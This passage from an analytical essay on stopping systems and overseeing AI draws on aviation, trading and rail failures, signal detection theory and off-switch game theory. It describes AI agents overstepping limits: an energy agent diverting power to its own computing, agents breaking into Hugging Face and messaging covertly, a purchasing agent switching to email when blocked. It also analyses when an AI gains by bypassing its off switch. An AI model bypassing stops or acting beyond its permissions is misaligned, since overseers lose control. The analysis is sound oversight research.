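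The Ethiopian pilots had identified the problem and used the stop meant for it. But cutting off the drive does not return a stabiliser to a safe position, so they still had to move it themselves, as the Denpasar crew had been able to do. The Ethiopian crew had only minutes to find out that the effect of a stop can depend on the state of the system when someone uses it.

Boeing later changed the software as well as the manuals and training. MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a wrong reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. These software changes make pilots less likely to need the stop that better training helps them use.

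### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Its staff could see almost from the start that something was wrong.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers that sent out orders. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when it had filled the total. In 2005 Knight moved the code that kept count and did not retest the rest of the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers but missed the last. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on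 Power Peg. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, they started the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer tracked how much had been filled.

The first sign was a series of automated e-mails to Knight's staff that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". The system began sending them at about 8.01 a.m. and had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts and its staff did not usually read them, so nobody acted.

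When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or give automatic warnings, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account pooled positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the system continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This was an understandable guess, since the new code was that week's change. But the code had also kept those servers from running Power Peg, and without it they began to malfunction like the eighth.

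By the time the router stopped sending orders, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in others. Knight still held those positions after it halted the router, and it took its loss on them.

The error at Knight was obvious, because no broker means to turn 212 orders into millions. In the SEC's view, the staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, they tried to repair the system, which, unlike disconnecting it, required them to understand software that the firm had retired nine years earlier. The Lion Air captain on the flight from Denpasar did the equivalent of disconnecting when he cut the drive to the stabiliser without knowing why it was moving.

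Disconnecting would still have interrupted service to customers whose orders the other seven servers were handling correctly, and whoever ordered it would have had to defend the decision if the alarm had turned out to be false. With losses running at $10 million a minute, disconnecting was worth these drawbacks. But Knight's monitoring was too poor to show staff the losses clearly, so the people deciding could not see how far the losses outweighed the drawbacks.

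### What counts as a safe state

A correct and well-meant stop can do great harm, as one did in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. Perez describes how, on the evening of 5 July, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which the running lead locomotive kept pressurised. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. With the locomotive shut down, air slowly leaked out of the brakes, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the middle of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

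The firefighters had good reason to stop the engine, because it was on fire, but they did not know that it was helping to hold the train in place. Canadian and US regulators responded with rules on how crews must secure unattended trains, because a stationary train on a slope may not be safe.

The AI Act does not define the safe state in which a system must halt or explain how to reach it, and Perez found no other AI law that does. This is probably because the same clause covers products as different as recruitment tools and medical devices, so a single definition would be too general to help an engineer much. For an industrial robot, a safe state might mean that the arm holds still without dropping its load. For a credit-scoring model, it might mean that no decision goes out until a person has made it.

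Because the term is left open, the provider has to interpret it for each product. This works reasonably well for machinery, where engineering standards already distinguish an immediate cut of power from a controlled stop followed by a cut. It works less well when safety depends on the deployer's arrangements. For example, software that ranks emergency calls by urgency is high-risk under the Act, and its provider can make sure it halts cleanly and passes its queue to human dispatchers. But whether that is safe depends on how many dispatchers are on shift, which the provider does not control.

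Some services have no safe halted state because people depend on them running. An aircraft in flight is one example. When the US regulator grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. Perez offers a harder, hypothetical case, in which an AI agent that manages a country's energy diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Stopping the agent is clearly right, but the plants take days to recover, and the population has no other water in the meantime. Some countries do depend on desalination, and in early September 2026 a bloom of bacteria in the sea shut down most of Israel's capacity.

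For services like these, a safe stop depends on having a backup ready, such as a second plant, a store of water, or staff who can still do the work by hand. Pressing a button doesn't create a backup, so an overseer has to know beforehand whether one exists. California's legislature addressed part of this problem in S.B. 1047, a bill on advanced AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

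Stopping can also be disruptive when the halted state is safe. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including users the order did not cover, and did not fully restore them until 1 July.

A stop can also do economic damage that outlasts it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for what was meant to be six months. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill itself presumably caused some of this. Still, anyone deciding whether to halt an industry, or a widely used AI service, needs at least a rough idea of the damage a stop could do, and expertise in the technology alone does not provide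 it.

### Six places to halt an agent

An AI agent has at least two parts. The model produces text, including requests such as "send this email", and an ordinary program carries out the requests, using whatever accounts and passwords it holds. This partly helps anyone who wants to stop the agent. If the model writes that it refuses to shut down, the text alone has no effect, and an administrator can revoke the program's passwords or cut its connection whatever the model produces.

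But the two parts often run on different companies' computers and act on systems that belong to others. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent, and halting it at any of them leaves something running or unresolved.

| Where to halt it | Who usually controls it | Why the halt is partial |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | The program may still carry out earlier instructions |
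| The program's access to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry, or find another tool or route |
| The server that runs the program | Deployer or cloud company | Someone or something can restart the program elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests already sent |
| The processors under the model | Chip maker or regulator | Export rules control who gets the chips, not whether they run |
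| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | Effects elsewhere remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

Suppose a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent starts ordering the wrong parts. The overseer blocks its access to the supplier's website, but it sends its orders by email instead. She gets the model provider to stop answering its requests, but it works through the forty orders already in its queue. She then has the server shut down, which stops new orders. By then the supplier has accepted thirty orders, the company's bank has paid for twelve of them, and the stock database lists parts the company didn't want.

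In a case this simple, she should have shut down the server first. But to do that, she would have had to know that the program and the model were separate, which server the program ran on, and whether another copy would start up in its place. Her stop button might be connected to any of the six places, and its label probably would not show which.

The list is also incomplete. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to a group of about 1,200 that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components, which they were meant to read but not change. Perez counts this channel as a further place to intervene, since closing it might have broken up the group while leaving every agent running. But someone would first have had to discover that the agents were communicating. Hugging Face could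 shut the intruders out of its own systems, but it did not control the model or the servers behind them.

This division of control is common in commercial services, but it isn't inevitable. A company that runs an openly available model on its own machines controls the model, the program and the servers, and one well-informed administrator could halt all three. A hobbyist whose agent runs entirely on a laptop can stop it nearly as well by switching off the laptop. Both avoid most of the coordination problem, but they still need to know what else the agent has acted on.

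Stopping the agent at any of the six places doesn't undo what it has already done. The emails it sent and the payments it made still stand, and the records it changed stay that way until someone corrects them. Cleaning up takes more skill than stopping the agent did. The purchasing overseer has to find every order the agent placed, possibly from logs damaged by a sudden loss of power, and cancel the wrong ones without cancelling the right ones. She can do this only if she can judge the agent's outputs.

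## How much is a stop worth to someone who cannot tell good outputs from bad?

The purchasing agent's overseer at least knew that the agent was ordering the wrong parts. Many overseers have to decide whether to stop a system without knowing if anything is wrong.

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to decide a batch of claims every night. Most nights this saves the staff some work, but now and then the system wrongly cuts off people who depend on the money. The clerk on duty can stop a run before its decisions take effect, and her colleagues do the batch by hand the next day. She cannot be sure whether tonight's run is bad, so stopping it may prevent harm or may discard good decisions.

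Let *p* be the chance that a run is harmful, *B* the benefit of a harmless run and *L* the loss from a harmful one. A stopped run is worth zero because it leaves the office where it would have been without the system. The clerk stops a share *h* of harmful runs, her hit rate, and a share *f* of harmless runs, her false-alarm rate.

If she never stops anything, the average run is worth

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.

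If she does use the button, the office gets the benefit only of the harmless runs she leaves alone, and suffers the loss only from the harmful runs she misses. The average run is then worth

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *p*(1 − *h*)*L*.

The difference is what the stop adds:

*phL* − (1 − *p*)*fB*.

Here *phL* is the harm she prevents and (1 − *p*)*fB* is the good work she throws away.

For example, a system might run once a night and be harmful one night in a hundred. If a good run gains 1 and a harmful run loses 50, the average run is worth 0.49 without a stop. A stop adds 0.5*h* − 0.99*f* to that average, where *h* is the hit rate (the share of harmful runs stopped) and *f* is the false-alarm rate (the share of good runs stopped). The stop therefore helps only if the hit rate is more than 1.98 times the false-alarm rate.

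The 1.98 is the ratio between two odds. Before the clerk has any evidence, the odds that a run is harmful are 1 to 99. Stopping breaks even at odds of 1 to 50, where preventing one loss of 50 offsets fifty lost nights at 1 each. The evidence therefore has to roughly double the odds of harm for stopping to break even.

A clerk who stops a tenth of all runs, whether or not they are harmful, lowers the system's value by 0.049 per run. One who stops 60% of the harmful runs and 5% of the harmless ones adds about 0.25 per run, which raises the system's value by half. She will not look very competent, though, because in 10,000 runs she stops 60 harmful ones and 495 harmless ones, so about 89% of her stops are false alarms. A manager who judged her by that figure might tell her to stop fewer runs, and that might well be a mistake.

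### Stopping at random

An overseer with no information about which runs are harmful stops harmful and harmless runs at the same rate, so *h* = *f*. If she stops a share *s* of all runs, the average run is worth (1 − *s*) times what it would be worth if she never stopped any. Her stops therefore reduce the net benefit of a system that does more good than harm. They also reduce the net harm of a system that does more harm than good, but the office could avoid all of that harm by not running the system. She can never do better than the better of two fixed choices, always running the system and never running it. This is true whether she tosses a coin or follows a strong feeling that is unrelated to whether the run is harmful.

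This is easy to miss when the harm is severe. Suppose the harm from a bad run is 1,000 instead of 50, perhaps because families lose their homes. The average run is now worth −9.01, and stopping a tenth of runs at random improves that to −8.11. The office could truthfully tell a regulator that its stop button had cut the expected harm by 10%, even though it would be better off without the system.

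| Policy | Average value per run if *L* = 50 | Average value per run if *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the system and never stop it | 0.49 | −9.01 |
| Stop 10% of runs at random | 0.44 | −8.11 |
| Stop 60% of harmful and 5% of harmless runs | 0.74 | −3.06 |
| Stop every harmful run and no others | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Never run the system | 0 | 0 |

When a bad run costs 1,000, even the good clerk does not make the system worth using. With her false-alarm rate of 5%, she would have to catch more than about 90% of harmful runs for using it to be better than not using it. So the most important decision is whether to deploy the system at all. A stop can look very valuable compared with running the system unsupervised, even when the office would do better not to use the system.

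The table also gives an upper limit on what a stop can add. With a loss of 50, a perfect overseer adds 0.5 per run, so the office should spend no more than that on training, warning software and staff time combined. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) derives a similar limit for alarms that halt an AI agent and make it start its task again. A halted run can still be worth something there, because the new attempt may succeed. If the alarm costs nothing and the two attempts are independent, restarting helps only when the new attempt's chance of success exceeds the share of alarms that interrupt attempts that would have succeeded, so even an accurate alarm can be of little use if the second attempt will probably fail too.

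Another measure is the highest false-alarm rate at which an overseer's stops still break even. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates this for software that monitors robots, by dividing the cost saved when the monitor cuts failed attempts short by the extra cost of a false alarm, including the time to reset the robot and try again. In the benefits office, with a loss of 50, the break-even rate is the hit rate divided by 1.98. A clerk who caught every harmful run could therefore stop half of the harmless ones and still break even, while one who caught a tenth could stop only 5%.

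### Sensitivity and response bias

Hit rates and false-alarm rates come from signal detection theory, which radar researchers helped develop in the 1940s and 1950s. A radar operator had to decide whether a mark on a noisy screen was an aircraft. An operator who reported every mark would miss no aircraft, but that wouldn't show he could tell aircraft from noise.

The theory therefore separates sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well someone can tell the two cases apart. Response bias is how readily they give one answer rather than the other, which depends on how much evidence they require. In the simplest version, harmful and harmless runs both produce varying amounts of suspicious-looking evidence, but harmful runs produce more on average. *d′* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The overseer with *h* = *f* has a *d′* of zero,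 and according to *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), someone with a *d′* of zero cannot distinguish the cases at all.

Two people can be equally sensitive and differ greatly in usefulness. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two hypothetical participants in a memory test for faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The other has rates of 98% and 50%. Both have a *d′* of about 2, but the second says "yes" more readily. If they worked as clerks in the benefits office with these same rates, and the loss were 50, the first would add 0.26 per run, while the second would lose 0.005 because she would stop so many good runs.

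*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how to find the best threshold from how often the target occurs, the judge's sensitivity, and how good or bad each outcome is. In the office, the clerk should stop whenever the evidence is at least 1.98 times as likely to come from a harmful run as from a harmless one, the same figure as before.

For a poor judge, a badly placed threshold can easily do more damage than the judgement does good. The safety researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues could pick the better of two research proposals perhaps 62% of the time, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.43. Spotting a harmful run is a different task, so this is only an illustration. With the best possible threshold, a clerk with that sensitivity would stop about 9% of harmful runs and 4% of harmless ones, adding 0.007 per run, or about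 1.5% of what a perfect overseer adds. If she instead stopped every run that looked more like a harmful one than a harmless one, she would stop 59% of harmful runs and 41% of harmless ones, and lose 0.12 per run, which is much worse than never stopping a run.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that oversight reduces risk only if overseers reliably detect errors, including both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Features of the task, the system and the person can change an overseer's sensitivity, her response bias or both. For example, a tight deadline probably makes errors harder to detect, while fear of blame for a missed error might make her report more errors without getting better at detecting them.

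Inaccuracy fits the theory easily, since a bone in an X-ray is either broken or not. Unfairness is harder because, as Langer and colleagues point out, someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a recruitment tool shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women. An overseer who stops the tool scores a hit if the standard is equal shortlisting rates, but the same stop might be a false alarm if the standard is equal chances for equally qualified people. Training cannot help her distinguish the two until her employer or the law picks a standard. She also cannot see the gap in shortlisting rates from any single rejection. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign this kind of problem to a slower form of oversight, in which overseers review many decisions over days or weeks to try to prevent future harm.

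The distinction between sensitivity and bias also matters when testing oversight tools. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), standard measures of accuracy and reliance do not reveal whether a tool's design has changed how much evidence people require. The paper compares AI tools that recommend an answer with tools that help people weigh hypotheses themselves, and reports that people using the hypothesis tools required roughly as much evidence as they did without AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same analysis to AI models that check other systems' recommendations. Giving such a checker a detailed record of how a recommendation was produced might make it accept more recommendations and miss more errors, or reject more recommendations whether or not they are correct. A single accuracy score cannot distinguish a checker that rejects more of everything from one that has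 become better at detecting errors. Only the second has become better at judging which outputs to stop, though rejecting more can help if the checker previously accepted too much.

### The value of information

Decision theorists reach the result about random stopping by a different argument. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never makes a rational person's decision worse on average, and improves it only if the evidence might change what they do. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces versions of the idea to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.

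The benefits office shows how the proof works. Suppose the clerk catches 60% of harmful runs because she feels uneasy on 60% of harmful nights, and that she also feels uneasy on 5% of harmless ones. Suppose too that a harmful run causes a loss of 50. If she let the system run on uneasy nights, those nights would contribute 0.0495 − 0.3, or about −0.25, to the average. Stopping on them contributes zero, so she should stop. Letting the system run on calm nights contributes 0.9405 − 0.2, or about 0.74, so she should let it run on those nights.

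Choosing separately for each kind of night gives her 0 + 0.74. Choosing once for all nights gives her 0.49 if she always runs the system or 0 if she never does. In general, choosing the best action for each piece of evidence cannot give a lower total than choosing one action for every case. The totals are equal when the same action is best whatever the evidence shows.

If a bad run costs 1,000, the clerk should stop the system every time. Her unease is as good a guide as before, but running the system loses money even on nights when she feels calm. Her information is worth nothing because no feeling she might have would justify a run. An overseer can therefore have some real ability to judge outputs without that ability having any value for a particular system.

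Good's theorem says that free evidence can never hurt, but it covers only people who use evidence well. Skyrms makes this assumption explicit in *The Value of Knowledge*, where the decision maker must be certain that she will update her beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. He gives the example of a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst option. The clerk who stops a tenth of runs at random is less perverse, but she is acting on something that is not evidence, so the theorem does not rule out her losing 0.049 and ending up worse off than someone with no button.

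*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the most that a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. Real people may gain less because they may misread a signal or give it the wrong weight. The paper adds that when a person works with an AI, the relevant value is usually that of their two signals together. A warning light that comes on only when the clerk is already uneasy would add little, however accurate it was.

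One source of information is more informative than another if it is at least as valuable in every possible decision. The mathematician David Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when one could produce the worse signal by adding noise to the better one (Tamuz, 2026, *The Value and Cost of Information*). Random stops are the least informative, since anyone can produce them from any signal by ignoring it and tossing a coin.

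When there are only two possibilities, such as harmful and harmless, Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) shows that the comparison depends on the two kinds of error, here missed harms and false alarms. Sometimes neither overseer is better overall. For example, the clerk stops 60% of harmful runs and 5% of harmless ones, while a more nervous colleague stops 90% and 30%. If a harmful run loses 50, the clerk adds 0.25 per run and her colleague adds only 0.15. If it loses 200, the system would lose 1.01 per run with no stop, but is worth 0.14 with the clerk and 0.49 with her colleague. An employer therefore cannot certify someone as a good overseer without saying what she will oversee.

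### Harm that builds up and harm that is immediate

So far the clerk has had to decide before she could see any effects. Many systems run for months, though, and a system's effects may show while there is still time to stop it.

Suppose an AI system controls the water pressure in a town's pipes and has set it slightly too high, which cracks the pipes and does 2 units of damage a day. On the fifth day, water comes up through the road. The overseer stops the system, which limits the damage to 10 units instead of the 200 it would have done over 100 days. She did not have to judge any output to do this, and may have looked at every pressure setting and found nothing odd.

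The saving depends on how soon the harm shows. If it first shows on day *d* and she acts at once, she saves 2 × (100 − *d*) units, which is 190 on day 5 but only 10 on day 95. A recruitment tool that turns away good candidates may be closer to the day 95 case, since an employer rarely finds out what became of the people it rejected. Each day of delay reduces the saving by 2 units, whether the evidence is late or the overseer is slow to act. Knight Capital's losses also grew with delay, but much faster. If they grew evenly, a halt after five minutes would have saved the firm around $400 million.

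Visible harm can still mislead an overseer, because pipes also leak for other reasons. Suppose that one such system in a hundred is harmful, that a harmless one brings a benefit of 1 a day, and that 5% of the harmless ones have an unrelated leak on day 5. An overseer who permanently shuts down every system with a leak prevents 1.9 units of harm on average but loses 4.7 units of benefit. If she instead pauses the system for three days while an engineer finds out whether it caused the leak, she loses only about 0.15 units of benefit to false alarms. She still prevents nearly all of the harm, provided that the engineer can find the cause. This is a good argument for stops that are easy to reverse.

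An overseer who judges single outputs poorly can also learn from seeing many of them over time. Tamuz describes an urn that holds either six red balls and four green or the reverse. Guessing from the colour of one drawn ball is right 60% of the time. After 101 draws, putting the ball back each time, guessing from the more common colour is right about 98% of the time. Similarly, someone who can barely tell a good decision from a bad one may eventually become quite sure that a system is faulty. This works only if her errors are independent. If she has a blind spot, she will miss the same kind of bad decision every time, however many she sees.

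None of this helps if the harm happens at once. Suppose that, instead of slowly cracking the pipes, the system causes a single surge that bursts the main. The overseer sees the water immediately and presses the button within a second, but the main has already burst. The stop is worth nothing against that harm, even though the button is the same and the evidence is just as clear. The first sign is the failure itself, so the overseer has no time to prevent it. Gaube and colleagues make the general point that the time between a warning sign and the failure limits what an overseer can do.

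Good's theorem assumes that gathering evidence does not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates this with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, assures Abbott that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Letting an AI system run to find out whether it causes irreversible harm is like lighting the match. To learn anything useful, we would have to test it somewhere the harm could not occur.

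Many real systems cause both immediate and cumulative harm. A hospital's dosing software, for example, might give a dangerous dose to two patients a day. Stopping it after day 5 limits the harm to 10 patients, instead of 200 by day 100. The stop helps the hospital a great deal, but it comes too late for those 10 patients, who would have needed someone able to spot a bad dose before it was given.

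### What the model leaves out

A stopped run is often worth much less than zero, because halting a system can itself do damage, as with the chemical plants and the freight train at Lac-Mégantic. Suppose that, in the benefits office example, each stop did 20 units of harm and a bad run still did 50. Catching a harmful run would then save only 30 units, and a false alarm would lose 21 instead of 1. The stop would be worth having only if the hit rate were more than about 69 times the false-alarm rate, up from 1.98 times. If a stop did as much harm as it prevented, no overseer could justify using it.

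The model also requires a known chance of harm. For a new AI system, nobody may know whether one run in a hundred is harmful or one in a thousand. At one in a thousand, with a loss of 50, the hit rate has to be about 20 times the false-alarm rate for stopping to be worthwhile. The clerk who catches 60% of harmful runs at a 5% false-alarm rate has a ratio of only 12, so she goes from adding 0.25 per run at one in a hundred to losing 0.02. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that if someone's beliefs are too vague to express as a single probability, Good's theorem no longer holds in general under plausible theories of how such a person should decide. She can then have reason to turn down free evidence.

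Adding benefits and losses together hides the fact that the office saves the work while the claimants lose the money. If the office bears only a tenth of the harm, it will treat a loss of 50 as a loss of 5, and by its reckoning the clerk should not stop a run until the evidence is about 20 times as likely to come from a harmful run as from a harmless one. An overseer who follows her employer's interests can therefore stop far too rarely even if she judges the outputs well. Some people would also object that saving staff time cannot make up for wrongly taking away someone's income, however many nights the savings add up over. On that view, *B* should count for little or nothing, which favours stopping more often and perhaps not using the system at all.

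Finally, the model treats the hit rate and the false-alarm rate as fixed. In practice, a tired clerk on her two-hundredth calm night may do worse than she did in training, and evidence from outside the system, such as complaints, may help her do better. The model also assumes that the AI's response to being watched does not affect the chance of catching a harmful run.

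## Does a stop keep its value when the AI knows more than the person holding it?

The benefits clerk's system behaved the same way whether or not she could stop it. A more capable AI system might take her stop button into account, either by asking before it acts or by acting before she can object. Researchers study this choice with small mathematical games between one person and one AI, in which the AI always picks the option that best serves its goal. Real systems are more complicated, so the games show what an AI has an incentive to do but don't predict what a particular product will do.

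### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the original model, in which an AI chooses whether to let a person decide on switching it off. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person it works for, but it doesn't know whether *U* is positive or negative. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

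The robot's only aim is to do well by the person. She knows *U*, and she allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth *U* in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is max(*U*, 0). Writing E for the average over everything the robot considers possible, its options are worth:

- E[*U*] if it acts at once;
- 0 if it switches itself off;
- E[max(*U*, 0)] if it waits.

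In every single case, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. Its average must then be at least as large as the better of the other two options:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

So waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could turn out either way. This is the same reasoning as in Good's theorem, with the person's answer as the free evidence.

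*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Sven Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Now suppose Rob is surer that Alice would approve, and thinks the value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Rob should still ask, even though it is 90% sure that Alice will approve, but the gain from asking has shrunk from 8 to 0.5.

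The robot leaves the switch alone only because the person's choice depends on *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting for her decision would help no more than the clerk's coin tosses did.

An AI that is far better than the person at the task can therefore still gain by waiting, as long as she knows something it doesn't, which in this game is whether she would like the result.

### When the person makes mistakes

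The proof holds only if the person always chooses correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the counterexample of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler can't tell good driving from bad, so an off switch within the toddler's reach would only add danger.

Adults choose better than toddlers, but even a few errors can make it better for the AI not to ask. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer a share *ε* of the time, perhaps because she isn't honest with herself about what she wants. If Rob is unsure, asking is worth 18 − 26*ε*, which beats booking outright unless she errs more than about 31% of the time. If Rob is 90% sure, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*ε*, and Neth calculates that an error rate of about 1.2% is enough to make booking without asking better. The more confident the AI is, the fewer mistakes a person can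 make before it does better without asking her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Its incentive to wait is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π* is the person's chance of allowing the action, and *π*′ is how fast that chance rises as the action gets better. Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what her judgement contributes, and the second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. If she cannot judge outputs at all, *π*′ is zero and the first term disappears, so waiting for her can never help. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors.

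Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If a designer adds doubt to strengthen the incentive, the robot chooses worse actions to propose. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for general-purpose systems.

### When the AI knows things the person does not

Alice knew everything about the hotel that mattered to her, but someone overseeing a superior system usually doesn't know everything that matters about the action she is judging. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation, while still assuming that the person is rational and that both sides have the same goals.

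In their File Deletion game, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code for the job that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following to both of them:

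| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code on the new system merely fails to delete the files.

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, running it is worth 2 on average, so she allows it. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

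They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. Running the legacy code yields +3 or −1. When the assistant asks, she can infer that the code is modern, so she stops it on version 1.0, which yields 0, and allows it on version 2.0, which yields +5. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other policy does as well.

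An assistant that always waits for the person's decision loses 3/4, because she stops legacy code that would have worked on version 1.0. She is right to stop it given what she knows. But an assistant that never asked her would earn only 1/2, since it doesn't know which version she has. Her stop is still very valuable here, provided the assistant consults her selectively.

If the assistant could also read the version number, the person's observations would be redundant, meaning that they would add nothing relevant to what the AI had already observed. Garber and colleagues prove (Proposition 4.3) that in such cases some optimal policy has the AI never wait for her, because the AI can work out any choice her information would justify and make that choice itself. An assistant that saw both the version and the code would run only matching code and earn 2.

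The proposition also holds with the roles reversed. If the AI's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy in which it always waits, as in the original off-switch game.

"Some optimal policy" allows for other policies that are equally good. An AI that waits for a person with redundant information can do just as well, as long as she approves everything it proposes. Her stop then does no harm but has no value, because she never uses it.

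The condition is demanding, so this is less bad for anyone overseeing a superior system than it looks. The AI must know everything relevant that the person knows, including what she wants, and it can know far more than she does without meeting that condition. The assistant could be the best programmer in the world and still need to ask her which version she has.

### More information, less waiting

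It would be natural to expect a better-informed person to get more say. Garber and colleagues show that the opposite can happen, using a variant with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by asking every time. She stops the code on either version 1 and allows it on 2.0, for an average of 1. If she sees the full number, the assistant should run type A without asking and consult her only about type B, which she stops only on 1.0, raising the average to 4/3.

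With the second digit, she can tell the version on which type B code is disastrous from the one on which it works. But she can use the digit fully only if she knows the code is type B, which she can tell because the assistant asked. If the assistant kept asking about everything, the second digit would raise the average only to 7/6.

So the number of times an AI asks permission is a poor measure of how useful its overseer is. The person in this example gets better results despite having less control than before. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

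The AI could address this by telling the person what it knows. If it can pass on everything it has observed, at least one optimal policy has it always wait for her. In the File Deletion game, a single word, "legacy" or "modern", would be enough, and the average would rise to 2. Partial communication is less dependable. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which allowing the AI one more possible message takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. A more capable system may also know things that its overseer cannot understand, as OpenAI's mathematics model probably did.

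A person can also be too slow to stop an AI because it knows something they don't. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator on the floor cannot see. A grab from a sound shelf is worth 430 to her, and one from a failing shelf is worth −840. She puts the chance of a failing bracket at 30%, so the grab looks worth 49 on average and she would allow it even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall into the aisle.

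If the operator understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it. She needs to know what the question means, but she doesn't need to understand brackets. Tong shows that she can learn this over repeated rounds from the robot's past questions and the results of earlier grabs. The example is slightly artificial because this robot, unlike the one in the original game, cannot cancel its own plan.

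### What changes if the AI wants something else

In all these games, the AI and the person receive the same payoff. But people want a stop largely because they fear an AI's goals may differ from theirs.

Let *V* be the action's value by the AI's own goal, while the person still decides by *U*. If the AI acts at once, it gets *V* every time. If it waits, it loses *V* whenever she stops it. Waiting beats acting only if the actions she stops are, on average, bad for the AI's goal too. This is guaranteed when the goals are the same, because she then stops only actions that are bad for both, but not when they differ.

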